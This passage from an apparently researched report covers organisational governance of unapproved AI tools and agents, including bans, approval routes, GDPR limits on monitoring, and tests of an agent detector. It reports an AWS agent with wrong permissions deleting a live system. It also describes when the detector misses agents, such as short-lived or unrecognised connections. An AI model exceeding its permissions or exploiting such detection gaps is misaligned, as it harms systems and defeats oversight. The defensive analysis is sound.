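Bans seem to reduce use. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations at the end of 2024. Around 6% said their employer prohibited chatbots. After adjusting for occupation, age, sex and experience, they found that a ban was associated with a rate of use about one-third of the baseline. But employers chose their own policies, and some may have banned chatbots because their staff had little need of them. Workers may also hide forbidden use, which would make bans look more effective than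 they are. On the other hand, the survey counted everyone who had ever used a chatbot for work, including people who stopped when the ban began, which makes bans look less effective.

People's stated intentions suggest a weaker effect. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) asked 595 students at a Norwegian business school to imagine either a course that allowed AI or one that banned it. The ban cut the share of men who intended to use AI from 87.3% to 66.7%, and the share of women from 82.8% to 45.6%. Women with top grades were especially likely to comply. If employees behave similarly, a ban mainly stops people who follow rules, who were probably the most careful users. Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned* reports a survey of 1,017 American desk workers by the accounting firm EisnerAmper,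 in which 28.3% said they would keep using AI if their employer banned it and another 14.5% said they might.

Some employees also lose more from a ban on AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom felt they had to choose between obeying a ban and keeping up with their work. Three used AI on a personal laptop and avoided it on company devices. Their employers' logs would miss this use, so a fall in logged use after a ban overstates how much the ban reduced AI use.

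The nearest thing to a before-and-after study covers a country rather than an organisation. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 Italian, Austrian and French users of GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Over the first two working days of the block, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release software. Releases then recovered, and the developers' total activity didn't change measurably. During the block, Italians also searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and used Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, more.

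Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people quickly found ways around Italy's block on ChatGPT. Some probably did, but developers could also have switched to Claude or Google's Bard, which *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes were still available. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, and cautions that the rise in circumvention covers all internet users. An employer's ban is stronger than a national one because the employer can dismiss people, but the employer can't block employees' own phones.

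### Samsung's ban and its later policy

Samsung's best-known leaks came after it lifted a ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Gizmodo's *Oops* reports that employees leaked confidential material to the chatbot only weeks later. One pasted in source code from a faulty semiconductor database and asked for a fix, and another submitted an entire meeting to get minutes. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) reports leaks by three engineers within about twenty days.

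Samsung then banned generative AI tools again. It threatened offenders in a memo with penalties up to dismissal, but later described the ban as temporary, according to Fortune (2023). However, KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reports that the chip division limited use of the tools without banning them entirely.

For a time, Samsung employees mainly had to use Gauss, the company's own model. Samsung later relaxed this rule to make work more efficient and opened ChatGPT to some departments under separate security procedures, SamMobile reports. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* announced that all Samsung employees in Korea, and everyone in its consumer devices division worldwide, would get the business version of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

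Nobody has published figures on how many Samsung employees used public chatbots during the ban, so it is unclear whether the ban worked. The case illustrates the danger of lifting a ban before data controls are ready. It also suggests that an in-house substitute was not enough, though Samsung may have had other reasons for buying ChatGPT, including its business with OpenAI.

### Bans on agents in 2026

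Companies responded to AI agents with a new round of bans. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can read what is on a computer and operate its mouse and keyboard. In February 2026 the South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun restricted its use internally, according to Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026). Kakao's notice, quoted in Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*, covered its corporate network and work devices. China's industry ministry warned about insecure installations but did not ban the agent. Meta banned OpenClaw, according to OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026).

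Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that OpenClaw's use kept growing, but this describes users in general, not the staff of these companies. Other agents can also cause harm while one is banned. In March 2026, Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* described a security incident at Meta that gave employees access to sensitive company and customer information, although Meta found no evidence that anyone had looked at it. At Amazon Web Services, an agent that had been given the wrong permissions deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

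In May 2026, a small American bank reported to the US financial regulator that an employee had uploaded customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. According to Bello and Hastings, the bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to data. The employee had used a personal device, which a block on the bank's network might not have covered. Tighter access is the more relevant fix, because it limits which records employees can upload from any device.

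Blocking a few tools is easier to defend than banning AI. In Netskope's 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report*, based on the security company's own monitoring, 90% of organisations blocked at least some AI applications. Netskope tracked more than 1,600 such applications, five times as many as a year earlier, but the average organisation used only 8, up from 6. Netskope, which sells blocking software, attributes this slow growth in use to the blocks, but few people would try hundreds of chatbots even if they could, so the blocks may have little to do with it. The insurer can reasonably block a tool that has no business use, or none that is safe, as long as handlers have another tool for the same task.

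### A model in which prohibition fails by assumption

Bello and Hastings also built a mathematical model of governance for "bring your own AI", meaning employees' use of personal AI accounts for work. Its main result is that prohibition leaves risk close to its baseline. The model has five levels of maturity and seven families of technical control, including DLP and filters on web traffic. It measures the gap between what security frameworks cover on paper and what an organisation can enforce:

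gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use)

The formula gives 0.77 on the assumption that organisations can enforce only a quarter of the frameworks' coverage when employees own the accounts.

| Level | Controls in use | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
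| 5. Optimized | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Prohibition scores badly because Bello and Hastings define it as a written ban with no technical controls and use that level as the baseline. If a company enforced its ban with three of the seven controls, the formula would give a gap of 0.47, the same as for the guardrails level. The model also provides no evidence that a sanctioned tool helps. The guardrails level includes one, along with staff training, but neither affects the score because Bello and Hastings saw no defensible way to quantify them.

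They varied the assumed 25% between 15% and 40% and found that the gap always shrank as they added controls, which the formula guarantees. They acknowledge this and describe the model as directional, not empirical. Canale and Soulis (2026) are less careful in *Detecting Shadow AI*, where they cite the result to support the claim that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. The claim is plausible, but the Danish and Norwegian figures support it better than the model does.

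### Tolerating and monitoring

An organisation that tolerates unapproved tools and monitors their use can learn which ones people want and what they use them for. Employees also have less reason to switch to their personal phones. But alerts often arrive after the data has left the organisation, and employees may assume a tool is allowed if nobody objects.

Many organisations tolerate unapproved AI use without monitoring it. Only 22% of the workers in EisnerAmper's survey said their employer monitored AI use, and Netskope found that half of organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI applications. It is unclear whether monitoring changes what people do. Canale and Soulis built a detector that makes the user of an unapproved agent acknowledge a notice, and tested it on simulated agents. They measured how well it found the agents but did not measure whether anyone stopped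 using one after reading the notice.

The insurer could tolerate harmless uses for a fixed period, perhaps two months, while it decides which tools to buy. It should not extend this tolerance to claimants' letters, because it cannot get a letter back later, whatever it decides.

### Supplying a sanctioned tool

People have less reason to use a personal account if the company gives them something as good. In the Danish survey, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use had used one for work, compared with 47% of other workers. Daily use was 25% where the employer had its own customised chatbot and 13% where it had none. These figures show that sanctioned tools are associated with more AI use, but not that they replace unapproved use. Workers with a customised chatbot were also more likely to use ChatGPT daily (16% against 10%), but many in-house chatbots are versions of ChatGPT,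 and the survey doesn't distinguish the company's version from a personal account.

Netskope's records are more direct evidence. Over a year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. Although most of that growth was in managed accounts, the number of people with personal accounts still rose, from 78 to about 141 for every 100 AI users at the start. Netskope had no comparison group, so the number with personal accounts might have risen further without the managed accounts, or the shift towards managed accounts might have had other causes.

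The share of people who used both sanctioned and unsanctioned accounts rose from 4% to 9%. Netskope takes this as a sign that the company's tool lacked features or convenience. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also found in interviews that unapproved use continued after approved tools arrived.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers. The experiment measured how they spent their time on emails, documents and meetings, but not whether they stopped using other chatbots. The insurer could run a similar trial to measure that. If it can't afford licences for everyone at once, it can choose the first departments at random and compare their traffic to personal AI accounts with that of the departments still waiting.

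### Approving by risk tier

An approved chatbot won't meet every need, and a department that wants to build something has to ask permission. Whether it asks depends largely on how long a decision takes. Suppose the insurer's reviewers can handle 10 requests a week and receive 9.8. A queue still builds up, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. If requests arrive at random, wait in one queue, and take randomly varying times to review, the mean time from request to decision is 1/(10 − 9.8) = 5 weeks.

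Now suppose that 70% of requests are low-risk and follow a pre-approved path, where the applicant accepts standard conditions and starts at once. The reviewers receive the other 2.94 requests a week. These are harder, so they can handle only 4 a week, but the mean time to a decision still falls to 1/(4 − 2.94), or about 0.9 weeks.

Hiring more staff would shorten the queue just as well at first, but the results would differ once the faster service attracted people who used to go around it.

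| Arrangement | Requests reviewed per week | Capacity per week | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One queue | 9.8 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| One queue, 10% more capacity | 9.8 | 11 | 0.8 weeks |
| The same, after total requests rise to 11 | 11 | 11 | Grows without limit |
| Pre-approved path for 70% | 2.94 | 4 | 0.9 weeks |
| The same, after total requests rise to 11 | 3.3 | 4 | 1.4 weeks |

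The 5-week wait may be an underestimate. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and can handle 4 hard requests in that time spends 10 hours on each. To get through 10 mixed requests a week, the same reviewer must spend about 1.4 hours on each easy one. When times differ that much, easy requests get stuck behind hard ones, and the mean wait in the single queue is nearly 10 weeks. In practice some applicants would give up, which would shorten the queue and make the service look better than it is.

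Even a wait of 0.9 weeks may be too long. The underwriter who would save 3 hours a week with a new tool loses nearly 3 hours by waiting, which is still more than the expected sanction of 0.8 hours. The route therefore has to give applicants something useful on the first day.

### Building the route, and how each part fails

No trial seems to have compared designs for an approval route, so the case for each part rests on reasoning and on why employees say they bypass controls. The insurer should expect to revise its first version.

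The route starts with a form that takes about ten minutes. Applicants have an incentive to understate the risk, because a low tier lets them start immediately. If the form asks whether the risk is high, most will answer no, some of them sincerely. It should ask for facts that someone can check, such as whether the system reads text from outside the company, which database it opens, and whether it can send anything or make payments. A program can then assign the tier. Reviewers should also inspect a random tenth of the pre-approved systems. With about 6.9 such requests a week, that is around 36 inspections a year, which take about an hour a week. If 10% of applicants understate their risk, reviewers have a 98% chance of finding at least one of them in a year.

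Published deadlines let departments plan around the wait. The insurer should base them on the slow cases as well as the mean. Under the assumptions of the queue example, 12% of reviewed requests take more than two weeks and 4% take more than three, so the team can usually meet a three-week deadline. Reviewers under pressure may send a form back with a question to restart the clock. Measuring from the first submission to the final answer removes the advantage of doing this. When reviewers miss a deadline, a named manager should have to decide the case within days. Approving late requests automatically would be a mistake in the top tier, because the hardest requests are the most likely to run late.

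While they wait, applicants can work in a ready-made environment with approved models, company login and logging. It should contain invented data and have no connection to customers or payments, so that the insurer can open it to any employee the same day. Such environments often fail because they are worse than what people can get at home. If the insurer's environment has a two-year-old model and blocks file uploads, analysts will go back to their own laptops. Before launch, a few heavy users of unapproved tools should try their real tasks in it, with personal details replaced, and the security function should fix or explain whatever doesn't work. A prototype may also prove so useful that people start relying on it without review. The insurer can limit this by deleting each workspace after 60 days unless the department applies to release its system.

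The release pipeline can do much of the checking. It can block a model that isn't in the registry, run the scan and the hostile test letters, and confirm that the system has its own account. This spares reviewers routine work and gives developers an answer in minutes. But someone has to track false alarms and fix the worst checks first, or developers will ask for the checks to be switched off.

Approvals go out of date when systems change. An approval for "the claims assistant" could cover almost anything the department later turns it into, so the approval should list the versions of the model and system prompt, the tools, the data sources, the kinds of case and the group of users. The deployment pipeline can compare each release with this list and block any release that contains something not on it. The approval can also state in advance which small changes, such as a corrected phrase in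 the prompt, need only automatic tests. The pipeline won't detect when a vendor replaces the model behind a purchased product, so the insurer needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice, and a fixed set of test cases to run every month.

The insurer can grant an exception when a system is worth running before every required control is ready. The exception should record what temporarily replaces the missing control, who accepts the risk and until when. Exceptions tend to become permanent because renewing one is much quicker than fixing the problem. If the insurer grants two a month and none ends, it will have 72 open after three years. If each ends after three months, only about six will be open at a time. The system's account should therefore expire on the same day as the exception, so that somebody has to act to keep the system running, whereas people can ignore a reminder email.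 A second renewal should go to a more senior manager, who must either pay for the missing control or close the system.

### The claims assistant's application

If the two analysts had applied before downloading anything, they would have stated on the form that the assistant reads letters from the public, some containing medical details, and drafts decisions for a handler to check. The program would have put the assistant in the top tier, with a decision due within three weeks.

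The analysts could have started work the same afternoon in the ready-made environment, using an open-weight model from the registry and several hundred invented letters. They would have learned within days whether the idea was any good. The backlog of real letters would have remained, but handlers could have used the approved chatbot to improve standard paragraphs that contain no information about claimants.

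The reviewers would probably have objected to the database account. The assistant needs an account that can open only the policy being handled, and the database administrator might need eight weeks to build it. Refusing the application until then would give the department a reason to go ahead without approval. The reviewers could instead grant an eight-week exception, limited to five handlers and to claims for household contents, which rarely involve medical details. The assistant would use an account that can read all contents policies but no others, and a second handler would check every draft. The head of claims would accept the risk in their own name, and the account would expire at the end of the eight weeks even if its replacement wasn't ready.

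A few months after release, the department might want the assistant to send refusal letters without a handler checking them. The pipeline would stop that version because the approval does not list a tool for sending letters. The reviewers would then have to raise the score for the assistant's powers from 2 to 3 and decide what could replace the handler, who had been the last person able to notice a manipulated draft.

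## Finding unapproved systems and deciding what to do with them

An approval process covers only the systems that people submit. The two analysts never submitted their claims assistant, so the insurer has to find it some other way. It can ask its staff, search records it already keeps, or install software that detects AI. It makes sense to start with the cheapest method and pay for the next one where gaps remain.

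### Six places to look

| Source, cheapest first | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people under an amnesty | A system's purpose, data and owner | People who distrust the promise, or don't think of their tool as AI |
| Expense and procurement records | Subscriptions, hardware and rented computing, with a name and date | Free tools, downloaded models, AI features in software already paid for |
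| Login and cloud logs | Tools opened with the company login, and programs connected to company data | Personal accounts, and programs that run on one machine |
| Network and DLP records | Traffic from company devices to known AI services | Phones, local models, and which program made a connection |
| Scans of code and keys | AI libraries, model names and providers' keys | Code kept outside the places scanned |
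| Software on work computers | Installed tools, running programs, local models | Personal devices, and systems that run elsewhere |

In an amnesty, employees can report unapproved AI without punishment. EPC Group, a consultancy, recommends a thirty-day period that the chief executive or finance chief announces in writing, with credit for whatever people disclose. There seem to be no published figures on how much an amnesty uncovers. Canale and Soulis note that 61% of employees in the KPMG and Melbourne survey had avoided revealing their use of AI. The insurer should ask how people get particular tasks done, such as drafting letters, because someone who runs a home-made program may answer no when asked about AI tools.

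Searching card statements is the traditional way to find unapproved cloud software. *Shadow MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that many security teams still rely on it, although an agent's tools can now run on a laptop without any purchase. Finance staff should look for charges for graphics cards and rented computing as well as the names of AI companies.

Login logs are least useful for detecting personal accounts. In a survey by Netskope (2026), 88% of respondents could not tell personal AI accounts from corporate ones. Logs and administrators' pages are more useful for finding automations inside company platforms. In a survey described in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on LLM platforms (47%). The policy database's log might reveal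 the claims assistant, because a person rarely opens hundreds of files an hour.

Network tools match traffic against a list of known services. Microsoft's list has more than 31,000 applications, and its tool can't discover any others. Canale and Soulis add that a network record doesn't identify the program behind a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same provider. Researchers can recognise some agents from the size and timing of encrypted messages, but similar techniques can also reveal a conversation's topic, which an employer doesn't need to know.

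Code scans find AI that developers have built into software. Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) draws on about 1.39 million code repositories and reports that only a third of an organisation's AI is visible to most security programmes. That figure compares the number of models with the number of all AI components, including databases and agent frameworks. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI systems are unapproved, and Canale and Soulis overstate what it shows when they use it to argue that most unapproved artifacts go unfound.

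Scanning for keys can reveal both an agent and its main weakness. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that the most common ways of connecting agents to company data expose highly privileged secrets. The insurer should scan shared drives as well as code repositories, since analysts outside engineering may never use a repository.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify an agent

A software inventory lists installed products, so it can miss a home-made agent, which may be just a few dozen lines of code run by an ordinary Python installation. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis asked whether a company could find such agents on its Windows computers.

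Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour, and agents also behave in a recognisable way. They keep a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages. But ordinary developer tools do this too. Installing a JavaScript package, for example, can download files and run commands.

Canale and Soulis distinguish a program's behaviour, such as the programs it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Suppose an agent contacts a language model every five seconds and runs a command each time. What they call its behavioural twin is harmless automation that runs the same code but contacts a public index of software packages instead. A detector that uses only behaviour can't distinguish the two programs, so it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the twin.

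This argument is logically valid, but how much it matters in practice depends on how closely real programs resemble agents. Canale and Soulis did not test a more sophisticated detector, which might use finer details such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives.

Agent Detector uses both behaviour and identity to find AI tools. It checks whether a program contacts a known model service or uses a local model, and whether it also starts a command shell, a program that carries out typed commands. Its catalogue has 184 service entries and signatures for 39 AI tools. It also checks settings, installed software and records of recent use, but doesn't read prompts or document contents. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds, and it is designed to run every hour.

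### How the detector performed

The test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. The agents contacted real services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands. The components were AI software that isn't an agent by itself, such as a program that queries a model but has no tools. The harmless workloads included three behavioural twins and several ordinary programming tasks. Canale and Soulis ran the whole test five times on one laptop and compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The table counts what each detector flagged in most of the runs.

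| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | False alarms (of 9) | AI components found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, programming languages only | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural detectors flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. The broader one also flagged the laptop's code editor and Windows Explorer.

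Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. Earlier versions had failed on one harmless workload and four agents, and Canale and Soulis fixed those faults before the final test, so these five programs no longer tested it fairly. Nine workloads are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 28%, a random set of nine would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

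The scans also ran within seconds of each agent starting, when detection is easiest. For some services, Agent Detector can recognise a connection for only a few minutes after it opens, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one open all day. Agent Detector also missed agents that ran too briefly, ran in a part of the computer it couldn't inspect, or used a service it didn't recognise.

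Another experiment tested an agent that worked in short bursts. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random times. If eight hourly scans each had an independent 38% chance, at least one would find the agent on 98% of the days when it was working. But the results are not independent when the scans and the agent both run on schedules. In the main test, Agent Detector found this agent in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights, a difference due only to when the scans ran. The insurer should therefore vary the scan times.

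Agent Detector found the test agent that used a local model, so it could find the claims assistant on a Windows computer, but not on a Linux server. Canale and Soulis propose a trial on a real workforce, which would show how often the detector interrupts people who have done nothing wrong.

### What employees must know about monitoring

Software that checks a laptop every hour also monitors the person who uses it. Canale and Soulis explain how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits this monitoring. An employer needs a legal basis, which for a private company is usually its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Employees' consent is seldom valid, because they can rarely refuse freely. The employer must tell employees about the monitoring and collect no more data than it needs. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to employees, the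 employer must first assess its effect on their privacy. Canale and Soulis advise assuming that an hourly scan requires this assessment.

Even a list of tool names can reveal when someone works if the scan records every hour that their agent is active. The insurer should therefore limit who can search the results and delete old ones.

French law goes further and prohibits employers from collecting personal information about employees with a device they have not told them about beforehand. A company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing a way to monitor their activity. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work. These requirements are another reason to offer an amnesty and check expense records before scanning laptops.

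Canale and Soulis believe that these rules favour a detector like theirs, which records tool names and shows the user a notice. Their reading is reasonable, but they have an interest in it. According to Microsoft's guidance, its own agent scans run without notifying users. A company in the EU that uses such scans has to inform its staff separately. Rules elsewhere differ, so a multinational company needs legal advice for each country.

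### When leaders report no unapproved agents

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a small program that connects an agent to a tool or data source, such as a browser or a database. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found at least one on the machines of 50.8% of developers. About 1 in 12 developers with an MCP server had a security problem that Snyk rated high or critical. The same scans found 4,524 different server configurations, according to Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026), so a security team would struggle to review them one by one.

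Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, found that 68% saw at least some unsanctioned AI use. The other 32% either saw none or didn't know. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their organisation. These figures are hard to reconcile with the CSIRO interviews, in which no participant reported an unapproved agent.

Both kinds of evidence may be accurate. Snyk studied developers, including early users of its product for securing agents, whereas a water company may employ few developers. Snyk's figures also don't distinguish approved MCP servers from unapproved ones, so they show that connected agents are common on developers' machines but don't show that half of developers break the rules.

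Still, an organisation's confidence that it knows about its agents is a poor guide to what a search would find. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey of unknown agents, which had 418 respondents, 68% said they were highly confident in their view of their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year. These shares add up to 150%, so at least half of respondents were in both groups. Some may have become confident because they had just found and dealt with an unknown agent. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) suggests that many organisations know enough about their agents for daily work but can't be sure they know about all of them.

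The reliability of a report that a company has no unapproved agents depends on how well someone searched for them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has one, and a search would find it 40% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 38%, and if nobody searched, it stays at 50%. A board that hears there are no unapproved agents should ask what search was done. Security staff can test the search by putting a harmless agent on several work computers and counting how many it finds.

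### How unapproved systems could multiply

Agents can write scripts, schedule tasks and set up MCP servers, all with the permissions of the person who runs them. Canale and Soulis call the results artifacts and argue that agents could make unapproved technology spread faster than before. They model the number of unapproved artifacts from one month to the next:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

- X(t) is the number of unapproved artifacts in month t.
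- A(t) is the number of employees using an unapproved agent that month.
- ρ is the number of artifacts each of those employees creates a month.
- δ is the share of artifacts that go out of use each month, because the organisation retires them or people abandon them.
- φ is the share of artifacts that can create others without a person's involvement.
- σ is the number of new artifacts that each of these creates a month.

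If σφ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the number in brackets is 1.05. Once the number of employees using agents levels off, the number of artifacts settles into growing about 5% a month, doubling roughly every 14 months.

If the organisation retires artifacts faster, so that δ = 0.15, the number in brackets is 0.95 and the total levels off. If every employee uses an unapproved agent and ρ = 0.5, the total settles at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artifacts per employee. Each month 1.5 of the 10 go out of use, existing artifacts create 1 new one, and the employee creates the other 0.5. Faster retirement therefore stops the growth, but leaves the total at ten times the level that the model gives for unapproved technology before agents.

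All these values are illustrative. Nobody has measured σ, and the prediction of exponential growth depends on it. If artifacts don't create other artifacts, σ = 0 and the total levels off for any positive δ. Canale and Soulis also point out that growth would eventually run into limits the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and people's attention.

The model also gives every artifact equal weight, so a script that renames files counts as much as the claims assistant. An organisation should focus on the few artifacts that could do serious harm, even if that barely changes the total. Finding unapproved systems achieves little unless someone acts on the findings. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for decommissioning agents.

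### Contain, assess, then decide

Blocking access was the most common response to unapproved AI in Okta's survey (35%), followed by bringing the tool under governance (29%). An immediate block makes sense when someone is entering customer data into a chatbot. But blocking a system that a whole department relies on may halt work and destroy evidence, and the department may rebuild the system in secret.

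The security function should first contain the data and credentials. It saves the logs and files, stops new sensitive data from going in, and replaces any password or key the system uses. If a credential may have leaked, staff should revoke it immediately, even if that breaks something else. Otherwise, they can first check which other programs depend on it. Many companies would be slow to revoke a credential. In Okta's survey, only 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes.

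The next step is to assess the system with the people who built it. Since it never went through approval, there may be no record of its purpose or permissions, and its builders may be the only people who know how it works. The insurer needs to know who uses the system, which data it has read and what decisions it has influenced. The insurer can then assign the system a risk tier in the usual way.

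Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems, which organisations phased out, replaced, or kept, with either the IT department or the business unit managing them. Phasing out a system is right if few people would miss it or nobody can make it safe. This has to include removing the model's weights, copies of data and accounts as well as the program. Replacement works if a sanctioned tool does the same job. If the system is useful and nothing approved can replace it, the organisation can adopt it, provided a named manager takes responsibility. The business unit may be better suited to manage the system if running it requires specialist knowledge of the unit's work, but the same controls apply.

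An adopted system should go through the normal approval route and get no priority over systems whose builders applied first. Otherwise departments will learn that they can get approval faster by building first and applying later.

### Duties to notify

Finding an unapproved system can trigger legal deadlines. Under the GDPR, an organisation has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also inform the people affected without undue delay. A breach doesn't require an attacker. The term includes any unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it, so it may cover a claimant's letter in a personal chatbot account.

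Unapproved use isn't automatically a breach. European regulators treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation can investigate briefly first, but it can't postpone the reporting deadline by declining to investigate. It must document every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. Insurers and other financial firms in the EU must also report major IT incidents to their regulators, and customer contracts may set shorter deadlines. Security staff should therefore involve the data protection lead on the first day.

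### What punishment does to disclosure

Fear of punishment may discourage people from using unapproved tools, but it may also discourage them from admitting that they use them. Evidence on the second effect is poor. Adaptive Security's *Why Do Employees Use Shadow AI* (2026) reports that hiding AI use is almost four times as common where employees have little trust in their organisation as where they have a lot. However, Adaptive Security is a vendor, and it compared levels of trust, which depend on much more than punishment.

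Immunity may not be enough to persuade the underwriter whose unapproved tool saves 3 hours a week to disclose it. If the chance of a sanction as bad as losing 40 hours is 10% over the next year, keeping quiet carries an expected loss of 4 hours. Disclosing the tool under an amnesty avoids that loss, but if the company then takes the tool away, the underwriter loses more than 4 hours within two weeks. An amnesty is therefore much more attractive if people can keep a harmless tool, or quickly get an approved one that works as well. Built In's *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees* cites a survey of 6,000 knowledge workers in which 46% said they would keep using unapproved tools even under a ban.

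If amnesties were frequent, employees would learn to wait for the next one. After the first, the insurer could promise that reporting oneself will always count in an employee's favour, and reserve discipline for people who conceal a system or continue after being told to stop. The announcement should exclude deliberate theft or fraud from the amnesty, and explain that the company may have to notify a regulator despite it.

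### The graphics card

Suppose the insurer is two weeks into an amnesty, and its finance department has begun to forward unusual computing expenses to the security team. One of the two analysts claims €1,900 for a graphics card, giving "letter backlog" as the reason. Someone from the security team phones about it and mentions the amnesty. The analyst had assumed the amnesty covered only chatbots, and takes ten minutes to explain the claims assistant.

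That afternoon, security staff save the logs, disconnect the assistant from the mailbox and the policy database, and hold any payments based on its recent drafts. They change the password of the database account, which breaks a weekly sales report that nobody knew used the same account. They also move the closed claims and the model's weights from the shared drive to restricted storage. Handlers go back to drafting by hand, with help from two colleagues in another department.

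Everyone in the company could open the shared drive. Its log shows that three employees who don't work on claims opened the folder of closed claims, some of which contain medical details. The data protection lead concludes that this was a personal data breach and reports it to the authority within 72 hours.

The assistant has drafted 4,000 decisions in five months. Reviewers check every payment above €5,000 and every payment to a recently changed bank account, then a random 300 of the rest. They find two mistakes but no sign of manipulation. As with the hostile test letters, finding no manipulation in a random sample of 300 can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which here would mean more than 30 manipulated drafts. The insurer keeps the full list in case a pattern appears later.

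The assistant had halved the backlog, and no approved tool does the same job, so the head of claims applies to adopt it. The reviewers retire the downloaded model because the analysts can't say exactly which version they used or where the file came from. The department keeps the application code and rebuilds the assistant around a model from the registry, using the handlers' written guide instead of closed claims. The reviewers handle the request in turn, under the usual three-week deadline. Meanwhile, finance staff search the past two years of expense claims for other graphics cards.

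## Who should be responsible for machine learning security

The claims assistant ran for five months without anyone taking responsibility for its security. An approved system at least has a named owner, but studies of the people who build models suggest that security can still end up as no team's responsibility, even when nobody is hiding anything.

### What practitioners said from 2020 to 2023

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed a developer and a security officer at each of 28 organisations, though in some small ones the same person did both jobs. All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI important. Only six were ready to assign staff to attacks on models, and only five had a working knowledge of such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives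 this as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results.)

Many interviewees expected someone else to have done the security work. Security analysts assumed that the makers of popular machine learning libraries had already hardened them against attack. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust models.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners in 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. Of these, 24% had never heard of any of four well-known attacks. Most could name someone who looked after the security of their models, but some at companies of every size answered "nobody". People who rated security as important knew no more about it than the others, so telling developers that it matters is probably not enough.

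*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 34.5% reported knowledge of security. Although 17.3% said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, only five people described an attack specific to machine learning, and two of them doubted that it was intentional. A security team that watches only for outsiders would miss one of the five cases, in which workers who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

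Organisations in that survey had more protections if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected an attack or had used machine learning for longer. Their size made no significant difference. They may have acted only after an incident, or their protections may have helped them notice incidents.

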